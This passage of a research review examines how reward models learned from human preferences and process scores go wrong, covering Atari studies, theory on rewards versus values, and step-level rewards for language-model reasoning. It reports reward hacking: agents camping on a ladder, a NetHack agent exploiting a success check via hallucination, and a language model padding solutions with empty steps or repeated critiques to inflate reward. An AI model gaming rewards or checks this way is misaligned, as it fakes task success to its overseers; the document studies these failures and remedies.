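| A label for correct or incorrect | Positive | Positive | Same |
| What people did | Positive for most | Positive but shrinking | Different |

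No single rule matches all three results. People's feedback is probably best described as a judgment of the latest move, positive if the move seems right or at least better than usual, with little attention to how much better. This is closer to the sign of an advantage than to a reward or a value. But nearly half of the participants in the first dog experiment gave rewards that depended on the tile and not on the direction, and most of Sophie's teachers used some rewards as hints. An agent that receives only a number can't tell which kind of feedback the person meant.

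## Atari agents trained from human choices

The people who trained virtual dogs gave every reward themselves, but an agent learning a video game may play for thousands of hours, far longer than anyone could spend rewarding it. Researchers therefore train a *reward model*, a program that learns from a limited number of human judgements and then rewards the agent automatically. Two studies tried this on games for the Atari, an early home console. The researchers treated the game score as the true reward. They hid it from the agents and used it to check how well the agents played.

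### From choices to rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent. For each pair, the person picked the clip in which better things happened, called it a tie, or said they couldn't tell. Each answer is called a *label*.

The reward model is a neural network that gives every moment of play a number. The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's *partial return*, which ignores whatever happens after the clip ends. The model predicts people's choices from the two partial returns, R₁ and R₂:

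probability of choosing clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip about 88% of the time. If the two are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

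The agent and the reward model learn at the same time. The agent plays for the model's current rewards, people compare clips of its latest play, and the model learns from their answers. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, which took about five hours for a typical game.

In the Atari experiments, the model's input was only the last four frames of the game, not the agent's action, so it rewarded the agent for being in a state. A person's expectations can therefore affect the reward. Suppose one clip shows an agent wandering between C and D in the corridor, and another shows it wandering between A and B. Neither clip contains any true reward, so someone judging only the clips would rate them equally, but someone thinking ahead would choose the first. The model could fit that choice only by giving C and D more reward than A and B.

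Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent this. In their instructions for the Atari games, they told people to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how many lives the player had left or how far it had got.

Both studies also used a simulated labeller, a program that chooses whichever clip has the higher true reward. It is a useful control because its choices depend only on the reward within each clip. If a reward model trained on its labels still rewards the agent for a means to an end, that reward can't have come from a labeller's expectations about what happens after the clip.

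### Where shaping helped and where it hurt

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels for each, and on eight simulated robotics tasks. In most of the games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. The exception was Enduro, a racing game where the player has to pass other cars. An agent that moves at random rarely passes one, so it has little to learn from. The labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

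This result supports the hypothesis, as the forager's reward for drinking did. But it comes from a single run, and the benefit again depended on the learning algorithm. With simulated labels, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 in Enduro, while the 2018 study used a different algorithm that scored 1,600 without human shaping.

Human labels also worked better than simulated ones on a task in which a robot called Ant has to walk, but the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

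On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. The simulated labeller had no expectations, so this shaping must have come from the learning procedure. Each label applies to a whole clip, not to the moment that earned the reward, so the moments before it probably received some of the credit.

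In another test, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played volleys that repeated forever. These labels were also simulated, so the behavior doesn't show that a person valued keeping the ball in play. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the way the agent's play changes during training. Clips from the start don't cover the situations a better agent will reach, so the reward model had learned only part of the true reward.

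### Human and simulated labels in nine games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to games where rewards are hard to find. They kept six of the seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps. Clips were 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. The largest labelling schedule gave the reward model 500 labels at the start and another 6,300 during training.

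In most games, human and simulated labels did about equally well. Human labels did better only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the better result to implicit shaping by the labellers and the worse results to attempts at shaping as well.

In Pong and Breakout, people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could therefore gain reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the game then restarted with an easy hit. This is a positive cycle, like the boat's.

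Pong is better evidence than Breakout. The 2017 instructions for Breakout listed hitting the ball as good play, so labellers given the same instructions would have favoured hits because they were told to. The instructions for Pong mentioned only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past one's own paddle. But many clips of under two seconds contain no point, and a labeller choosing between two such clips may well favour the one with a good hit. The hit is good because of what may follow, so the choice reflects what the labeller expects to happen after the clip ends.

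Ibarz and colleagues had thought human labels might help most in games that are hard to explore, where a person could point the agent in the right direction. Their analysis showed that labellers did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but these preferences produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The labellers presumably wanted the agent to continue what it was doing in the clip, as Sophie's teachers did when they rewarded an empty bowl on the shelf. But the reward model could represent this only as a higher reward for the states in the clip.

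This is the most direct evidence in either study that human expectations can spoil a learned reward, but there is little of it. Ibarz and colleagues describe the pits in two sentences and do not say how often they occurred or in which games. For each game, they had only one run with human labels to examine, compared with three for each simulated condition.

Recordings of the expert gave more reliable guidance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from labels alone but did once they could also imitate the expert.

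### The ladder and the window

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took models from successful runs, froze them so that they stopped learning, and trained a new agent from scratch on each one. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

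Ibarz and colleagues link to videos of these failures, and Marklund and colleagues describe two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a detective game, a suspect was hiding behind a window. The agent paced left and right below the window and sometimes jumped, but missed the suspect.

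Marklund and colleagues compare the ladder to the instrumental goal in their three-state example. The agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely, but they say it can reach the key, its terminal goal, only once because the game then ends. But Ibarz and colleagues joined successive games into one endless run, so the agent could have reached the key again in the next game. This makes the comparison closer, because the agent in the three-state example can also return to the terminal goal after a long wait.

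The original agents, whose reward models kept learning, avoided lasting failures of this kind. If one had started to wait on the ladder, the labeller would have seen clips of it waiting, and the reward for waiting would have fallen. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily, especially when some labels were wrong, but found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original agents scored about 3,000, while an agent that learned from the true score with the same algorithm scored 4,640. In Private Eye, the original agents scored 52,000 and the true-score agent scored 42,500.

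However, the reward pits formed while people were still labelling. More labels can correct a reward model that has misunderstood the labeller, but they will reinforce the error if the labeller keeps preferring the clips on the ladder. The simulated labeller never does this, but people might, given how long the dog trainers kept praising correct steps.

### Whose choices trained the frozen models

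The usual explanation is that the agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed on the ladder because people had valued being there. Marklund and colleagues write that the learned reward function rewarded high-value states, and Van Roy's lecture notes attribute the choices used in training to humans. Van Roy also credits the example to Christiano and colleagues, but Montezuma's Revenge was not among the seven Atari games they used.

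The frozen models very likely learned from the simulated labeller, though Ibarz and colleagues do not say so outright. They took each frozen model from the "best seed", meaning the best of several runs, but there was only one run with human labels. The frozen models also came from successful runs, and training with human labels had failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Finally, an appendix discusses the exploits in a list of observations about simulated labels.

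If so, the ladder case cannot be evidence of human anticipation. The simulated labeller gives zero to a clip that ends on the top rung without the key, the same score as a clip in which the agent stands idle at the bottom. According to the appendix, the cause was instead that the models got the timing of rewards slightly wrong.

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the key is worth 1, and the reward model spreads that value evenly over the 25 steps of a clip that ends with the key, because it can't identify which step produced the reward. Each step is then worth 0.04. The agents in this study had a γ of 0.99, so an agent that passes through all 25 steps collects a discounted reward of about 0.89. An agent that stops at one of them and stays collects 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4. The original agent seldom stopped on the ladder, so few clips showed the top rung without the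 key and almost no labels contradicted the model. A new agent that tried stopping there would therefore receive the higher reward.

Imprecise timing could also explain the agent's behavior at the window. A model that can't identify the moment of the catch might well reward both standing under the window and jumping at it. Marklund and colleagues instead treat the missed jumps as separate from conflation, because the model seemed to reward almost catching the suspect.

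Human knowledge may still have entered the frozen models through automatic labels. In some runs, the software labelled clips of the expert as better than clips of the agent's early play. The expert climbs the ladder to get the key, so these labels could have raised the reward for everything along the expert's route, including the ladder, even though nobody had judged the ladder promising. The successful run in Private Eye probably used automatic labels, because the other labels seriously hurt the agent's performance in that game without them.

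The ladder case therefore supports only part of Marklund and colleagues' argument. It shows that an agent rewarded for being partway to a goal may stop there, even in a game much more complex than their three-state example. The evidence that people's choices produce such rewards comes instead from the play in Pong and Breakout and the brief report of reward pits.

### Why human labels failed in Montezuma's Revenge

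When people labelled the clips in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues partly attribute this to labelling mistakes and to the labellers punishing the agent for dying, which does not lower the game score.

Penalising death arguably also treats a means as an end, since a player who only wants points needs to stay alive mainly to score more. An agent can avoid dying by doing very little, so a large enough penalty would explain the passivity. But the simulated labeller also penalised the end of a game in Montezuma's Revenge, and its agents still learned to play. The human labellers may have penalised every lost life, or penalised death more heavily than the simulated labeller did.

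Ibarz and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of the human labels were wrong. They added errors at similar rates to simulated labels and found little effect in most games, but a serious one in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are so rare that most pairs of clips are ties, so the model has few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Careless mistakes alone would therefore have hurt the agent in that game, even if the labellers had judged only what each clip showed.

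No experiment separated the two explanations from each other or from the reward pits, so this game provides little evidence of how much harm human expectations did.

Agents can also fail at a task when the labels are simulated and the reward model keeps learning. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface for air. None of the agents learned to surface, because staying underwater gave them more time to shoot enemies, which outweighed the small penalty for ending the game. The labels also made it hard to learn how much more a full load of rescued divers was worth than a hit on an enemy, because each label records only which of two clips is better, not by how much.

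### Learned rewards after 2018

Later work confirms that a frozen reward model can fail even when it reflects no human expectations. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on simpler tasks, using only simulated labels. In one task, a simulated robot had to run. When the original agent practised more between rounds of labelling, it ran better, but new agents trained with its frozen reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled agent's clips nearly all show good running, so the model learns too little about the stages between bad running and good.

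In a second task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agent rarely entered the other room, and some reward models accidentally gave states there high rewards, which new agents could then pursue. Averaging five reward models made the accidental rewards smaller and removed the problem. McKinney and colleagues warn that the failures in Atari may have had a different cause.

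They also argue that a reward model that works only for the agent trained alongside it is at most a learning aid, not a description of the task. By that standard, the original Atari agents' good scores show that the changing rewards guided them well, but not that any one version of the reward specified the game.

Freezing a reward model is not harmful in itself. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models that had learned from observed rewards instead of human choices. An agent could safely continue training on a frozen model if the model already captured the true reward. If it did not, the agent exploited the model's errors.

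A designer can also look for such errors before the agent acts on them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a program invented behaviour that the reward model rated highly and requested feedback on it. In a navigation task with the goal up and to the right, reward models trained by standard methods rewarded moving in that direction even after the agent had passed the goal. A model trained on the invented examples rarely mistook a neutral or unsafe state for a good one, and the agent completed the task. McKinney and colleagues point out that the method needs a model of the environment to invent the behaviour.

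A shaped reward can also help an agent exploit faults in the check that stands in for the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues with NetHack, a complex dungeon game. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, and their agent reached an unprecedented 40% success rate at finding a character called the Oracle. It did so by having its character take a drug and hallucinate. The automatic check looked only for the Oracle's image next to the player, so it counted the hallucination as success. The researchers speculated that the learned reward had led the agent to explore more deeply and discover rarer parts of the game.

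## Separating what people want from what they expect

A person comparing two clips of an agent might judge the rewards earned in each clip, the quality of the agent's decisions, or the position the agent ends up in. The Atari reward models were trained as if people judged the rewards. Researchers have since worked out what such models learn if people judge the decisions or the final position instead. The results seem to conflict, because the learned reward can keep the agent from ever finishing under one set of assumptions but helps it learn the task faster under another.

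### Three ways to score a clip

Each account gives a clip a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will choose one clip over the other, by the same formula as in the Atari studies:

- partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ
- summed advantage = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ
- bootstrapped return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(last state)

Here r is the true reward for a step, A is the advantage of the action taken, and V is the value the person assigns to the state in which the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the second account in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using the term *regret* for the summed advantage with its sign reversed. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the third, in which V can be wrong.

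Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting. The value of a square is then minus its distance from the goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2.

| Clip of two steps | Partial return | Summed advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 3 squares from the goal, moves towards it | −2 | 0 | −3 |
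| Starts 3 squares from the goal, moves away | −2 | −4 | −7 |
| Starts 12 squares from the goal, moves towards it | −2 | 0 | −12 |

Partial return is equal for the first two clips, so it predicts that people will choose each half the time. The other two accounts both predict that about 98% will choose the first, but they differ on the second and third clips. Someone who judges the agent's decisions prefers the third clip, in which the agent heads the right way, while someone who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the second, in which the agent is still closer to the goal.

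The accounts also differ on luck. A clip of someone buying the winning lottery ticket has a high partial return and a high bootstrapped return, but its summed advantage is negative because buying a ticket is usually a bad decision.

### When the standard method learns value

Marklund and colleagues asked what happens if people choose by bootstrapped return while the training method assumes partial return. Their Theorem 2 covers pairs of one-step clips that start from the same state. The reward for that state cancels out because it is the same in both clips, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches. The standard method learns a reward for each state, and the starting state's reward cancels out there too. The method can therefore fit the choices only if its rewards for the two end states differ by exactly as much as their values do.

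The theorem also requires that the number of comparisons be unlimited and that the comparisons connect all the states. Two states are connected if some pair of clips offers them as alternative outcomes, or if a chain of such pairs links them. The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. This is the reward in the hypothesis, and the agent receives it even though nobody decided to reward means to an end.

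The three-state example can easily meet these conditions. Comparisons that start in the common state connect it to the instrumental goal, and comparisons that start at the instrumental goal connect that to the terminal goal. Theorem 3 says that the best policy for the learned reward then has the lowest possible average, −1, whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

Any M above about 1.08 is enough when ε is 1/15, and any M above about 2.33 is enough when ε is 1/2. Theorem 1 needed a large M and a small ε because it covered rewards containing only a little value, whereas the learned reward here consists entirely of value.

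Real clips last more than one step, so the true reward counts at every step, while the value counts only once, at the end. Marklund and colleagues say that the standard method then learns some mixture of the two, but they do not calculate it. The mixture also depends on which clips people see. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5. If researchers often show the first action leading to a state worth 1 and the second leading to a state worth −1, people will prefer the first clip, because its bootstrapped return is 1 and the other's is −0.5. The method can then learn that the first action earns more, even if people value the states correctly.

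### When it learns advantage instead

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same kind of calculation for people who judge by summed advantage. In that case, the standard method learns each action's advantage and treats it as a reward.

If the learned advantages are exact, this mistake does no harm. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent maximizes its total only by always choosing a best action. Potential-based shaping produces the same rewards when the potentials are the exact values, and these rewards speed up learning. In tests on 100 grid worlds, a Q-learning agent learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated choices than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantages.

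The conflict with Theorem 2 comes partly from whether a reward model can reward actions or only states. In the four-square corridor, for example, the agent might step from C to D in one clip and stay in C in another. Because both clips start in C, people prefer the step by the same margin whether they judge by summed advantage or by bootstrapped return. A model that rewards only states, as in Theorem 2, has to give D more reward than C, and the agent can then collect that reward by staying in D. A model that rewards actions can reward the step itself. The Atari models were closer to rewarding only states because their only input was a few frames of the game, although those frames can show some movement.

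How people judge clips matters more when the clips start in different places. If they judge by bootstrapped return, they prefer waiting in D to waiting in A because D is closer to the goal, so even a model that rewards actions would learn to reward waiting in D. If they judge by summed advantage, they consider waiting a mistake in both squares.

### Errors in the learned advantages

Learned advantages are never exact, and they are especially likely to all be too high or too low by the same amount. If both clips in a pair have the same number of steps, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices, so the choices don't determine whether the best action in a state earns exactly 0, or slightly more or less.

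In the corridor, finishing from D has an advantage of 0 and staying there has an advantage of −0.1. If every learned advantage is 0.2 too high, finishing earns 0.2 once and staying earns 0.1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, staying forever is worth 1, so the agent never finishes. If every learned advantage is 0.2 too low, staying loses 0.3 per step and the agent finishes at once. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage finishes in both cases.

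Knox and colleagues generalised this, predicting that an agent that maximises its total reward will never end the task if some loop earns positive learned reward, and will always end it if every loop earns negative reward. If the best loop's reward is positive when the task should end, or negative when it should continue, such an agent should therefore do worse than one that picks the action with the highest learned reward at each step.

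They tested this on 90 grid worlds of three to ten squares. The best policy eventually ended the task in 60 of them and continued forever in the other 30. They tested each world with 10, 100 and 1,000 simulated choices, between clips of one or two steps, with and without random errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and the difference was in the predicted direction in 73 of these. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

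This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the prediction came from an analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used to test it. The researchers also could not explain what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't count on getting the right sign.

Clips that continue after the task has ended reduce the problem. If an agent reaches the goal after one step of a three-step clip, the researchers can fill the remaining two steps with a state in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. Adding the same amount to every real step then changes how this clip compares with one that has three real steps, so the choices help show where 0 is on the reward scale. In 30 grid worlds, including these extra steps moved the highest learned number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Without these steps, the agents that maximised total reward did badly.

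Knox and colleagues also reinterpret the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compared single responses, and the training treated each response as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting γ to 0. That is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because a response can affect later turns. If the score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring response is correct whatever γ is.

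### Which account fits people's choices

In 2022, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare three-step clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid to find out how people choose. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step lost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Before comparing clips, the workers learned these numbers and drove the van themselves. Of 143 participants, the researchers kept the 50 who passed a test of the rules and never preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices.

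People's expectations clearly affected their choices. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the value of the van's position rose more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Summed advantage also predicted the choices better than partial return did, though neither came close to describing them fully. The average prediction error was 0.57 for summed advantage, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means that summed advantage gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for partial return.

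A better account also made more difference when data was scarce. With about 90 choices or fewer, the method that assumed summed advantage trained the van to drive near-optimally more often than the method that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both methods always succeeded. However, the partial-return method had done worse than random driving until the researchers added pairs for people to choose between that were collected to help it.

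The study provides less evidence about bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues tested a version of it with exact values, and the rewards learned using summed advantage were as good or better. But nothing in the task happened by chance, so the two accounts could differ only on clips that started in different places. The workers had also just learned the rules, so the study couldn't show how people judge clips when they are wrong about the environment.

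### Teaching people to judge differently

If people could learn to judge by partial return, their expectations would stay out of the reward. Christiano and colleagues tried this by giving people written instructions to consider only what happened in the clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested stronger methods in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly on the delivery task, and compared the people who received each kind of help with people who received none.

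| Method | Chosen account | People in the group | Did choices move towards it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Show each clip's score | Summed advantage | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach people to calculate it | Summed advantage | 10 | Yes | Yes |
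| Teach it, then switch to a new task | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new task | Summed advantage | 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed advantage | 9 | Not reliably | Yes |

Showing the scores worked well, but a designer who could calculate them would already know the true reward. Changing the question is the easiest method in practice but had the smallest effects. The question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for summed advantage.

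By default, people seem to judge decisions. In the new task, summed advantage matched the judgments of people without special training better than partial return matched those of people trained to use it. The researchers suspect that training in summed advantage didn't carry over because calculating it tired people out. The groups were small. The mixed results for the learned rewards suggest that getting people to follow a rule doesn't help much if the rule doesn't determine the reward. The researchers attribute the one case in which training made the reward worse to this problem.

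### Learning reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy prefer to change the learning method rather than how people choose. Their method assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return. It learns a reward for each action in each state and a value for each state from their choices. The designer then trains the agent on the rewards and discards the values.

Clips that end in the same state show how people's choices can separate what they want from what they expect. Suppose one clip shows an agent waiting in D for three steps, and another shows an agent walking down the corridor from A to D. Neither agent earns any true reward and both end in D, so a person who judges by bootstrapped return has no preference. The method therefore can't give waiting in D more reward than walking there. If the person prefers either clip to one that ends in A, the method can account for that preference by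 giving D a higher value.

A theorem based on two axioms supports this. The first axiom is that some reward function captures what the person wants from endless sequences of events, including gambles between them. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following it. They can be wrong about that future, but they must imagine it by the same rules for every clip, and under those rules the starting point must not matter in the long run. Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some combination of rewards and values reproduces the person's choices between clips, and that in any such combination the rewards express what the person wants. The learned values can contain the person's mistakes without affecting the rewards.

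### A person who is wrong about the map

Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge of a grid, and another shows it taking two steps and staying away from the edge. A person who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the first clip, even though a wall actually blocks the way.

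An agent that knows about the wall but treats this choice as an accurate judgement of the robot's decision will conclude that the person wants the robot at the left edge. If the method treats the person's advantages as rewards, the agent earns reward for moving left from the leftmost square, so it walks into the wall repeatedly. A person would notice the wall after the first attempt and turn round. With the method that learns reward and value together, the mistake becomes part of the value it learns for the left edge, provided the person judged by bootstrapped return.

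Marklund and Van Roy tested their method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the opposite side, and so gave high values to all four corners. The method recovered the same reward from both people, although they made different choices. After about 15,000 comparisons, the learned rewards were typically off by 0.1, with true rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

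This is a lot of data for 25 squares, nearly three times what Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. The researchers had made the test harder by removing pairs in which both clips ended in the same square. The method learned faster when they used only those pairs. It learned much more slowly when they multiplied the values by 2, 4 or 8, because large values obscure the effect of the rewards.

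An error of 0.1 could still matter. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent stays at the instrumental goal forever if the reward there is too high by about 0.11 on the same scale. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

### What the method assumes

The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, and real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether each method would learn what people want if it had unlimited data:

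| How people choose | Method assumes partial return | Method assumes summed advantage | Method assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Summed advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summed advantage, wrong beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, because it includes partial return as the case in which all the values are 0. But the third row is a serious gap, because someone who judges decisions using mistaken beliefs about the environment can mislead all three methods. The delivery data fit summed advantage better than partial return, and people are often wrong about complex environments.

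The method also assumes that people see everything relevant in a clip and that watching one doesn't change their beliefs. Both assumptions could fail in the treasure example, where a clip of the robot hitting the wall would correct the person's mistake. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the method to people who are unsure about the environment and learn from what they see.

### When no reward would satisfy a mistaken person

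A more basic objection is that there may be no single correct reward to recover. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot choosing between two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person wants the safe state but has confused the switches. They would accept only a reward that makes the robot press the switch they believe is safe, which actually leads to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense in such cases to look for one "true" reward that works both in the person's picture of the environment and in the real one.

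The example depends on what can be rewarded. In this framework rewards attach to actions, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can be rewarded only for pressing a switch. If the designer could reward it for ending up in the safe state, the same reward would work whether the switches worked as the person believes or as they actually do. The person would expect the robot to press one switch, and the robot, knowing how the switches actually work, would press the other. The person's mistake matters only because the reward is for pressing a switch, which is just a means of reaching the safe state.

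The objection still applies in practice, because people often specify rewards for actions and may reject correct behaviour that looks wrong to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot infer from the given reward which states the person expects it to reach or avoid, and ask the person when it is unsure. It should then look for a policy that meets those expectations in the real environment, or recognise that none exists.

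## Language models rewarded for each step of reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. A program can check the answer, so the simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. However, this reward doesn't show which step of a long solution went wrong. A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step of the solution as it is written. Here the state is everything written so far, and the action is the next step.

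Scores for each step of reasoning are useful for choosing between finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a process reward model, which gives such scores, and had it pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its picks were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for the most common answer. But when they rewarded a language model with the sum of the reward model's scores, its training broke down after 25 steps.

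### What the scores measure

Some scores are based on people's judgments. Cheng and colleagues, for example, trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked whether each step of a solution was correct.

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers compute the scores instead. They take an unfinished solution, let a language model finish it many times, and count how often the final answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the score is 0.75. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that this score estimates value.

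The two methods can give different results. A correct step that leads to a dead end gets a good label from a person but a low computed score. A mistake that the model usually corrects later gets a bad label but a high computed score. Both methods tend to rate an empty step well, such as restating the problem halfway through a promising solution, because it contains no error and doesn't change the chance of success.

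Some methods give steps even higher scores. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to finish the solution succeeded. If each attempt has a 40% chance, at least one of the eight succeeds 98% of the time. Scores learned from these labels therefore show whether the model still has a reasonable chance of succeeding, and they stay close to 1 through most of a promising solution.

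### One solution, three rewards

Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. Its first two steps score 0.5 and 0.8. It then adds an empty step, which also scores 0.8.

| Reward | Two real steps | With one empty step | With ten empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 1.3 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Change from step to step | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

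Only summing the step rewards gives the model credit for empty steps. The sum rewards the model for every step it spends in a promising position, so the model can earn more by adding text that changes nothing.

Rewarding the change in score gives nothing for an empty step, but on its own it still gives 0.4 for reaching a position that the scorer rates highly. To get the guarantee of potential-based shaping, the designer has to keep the reward for a correct answer and set the potential to zero when the solution ends. The last change is then −0.8, and the changes add up to −0.4 for every solution to this problem, good or bad.

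Using the lowest step score as the reward has a different weakness, which is that the model can get a higher reward by leaving steps out. Suppose a scorer that checks only for errors gives 0.95 to a harmless opening sentence. A solution with only this sentence has a lowest score of 0.95, almost twice that of the real solution.

### Solutions padded with empty steps

Gao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the score of every step. After one pass through the training problems, its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.90% to 11.16%. The same model reached 30.58% when rewarded only for correct answers.

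In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 each, without carrying them out. It then wrote steps containing only a word or an emoji. Some of these scored as little as 0.12, but every positive score added to the total reward. The total reached 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

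The model behaved like the boat that circled in the lagoon, except that the model didn't have to wait for targets to reappear. It was still rewarded for a correct answer, but that reward was too small to matter when the model could collect unlimited reward by adding empty steps.

Gao and colleagues first looked at two familiar remedies, a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps. In artificially padded solutions, both could still favour some kinds of repetition over the original solution. They then proposed two others:

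- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 become −0.2, 0 and 0, so an empty step can't earn anything.
- *Delta* rewards a step with its own score minus the score of the next step, and drops the score of the last step.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, the reverse of potential-based shaping. For any step except the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its own score plus the reward for a correct answer. Later scores cancel out, so the model can't raise a step's credit by adding more steps after it. In effect, Delta uses the value estimate as a score for the next action.

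With both remedies, the model reached 31.44%, 0.86 percentage points more than with the reward for correct answers alone. The combination did better on MATH for five of six models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and worse for one, by 0.4. The remedies clearly removed the harm, but differences this small could be due to chance, so the evidence that the step scores then added anything is weak.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and excessive length. The problem has persisted in other forms. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and earned a process reward when they resembled critiques written by people. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed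 the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of success. They measure this as the change in the chance that a different model, the *prover*, would finish the solution correctly. Using the trained model's own chance wouldn't help, because standard training already compares how well the model does after a step with how well it usually does. Adding the same comparison as a reward leads to the same updates.

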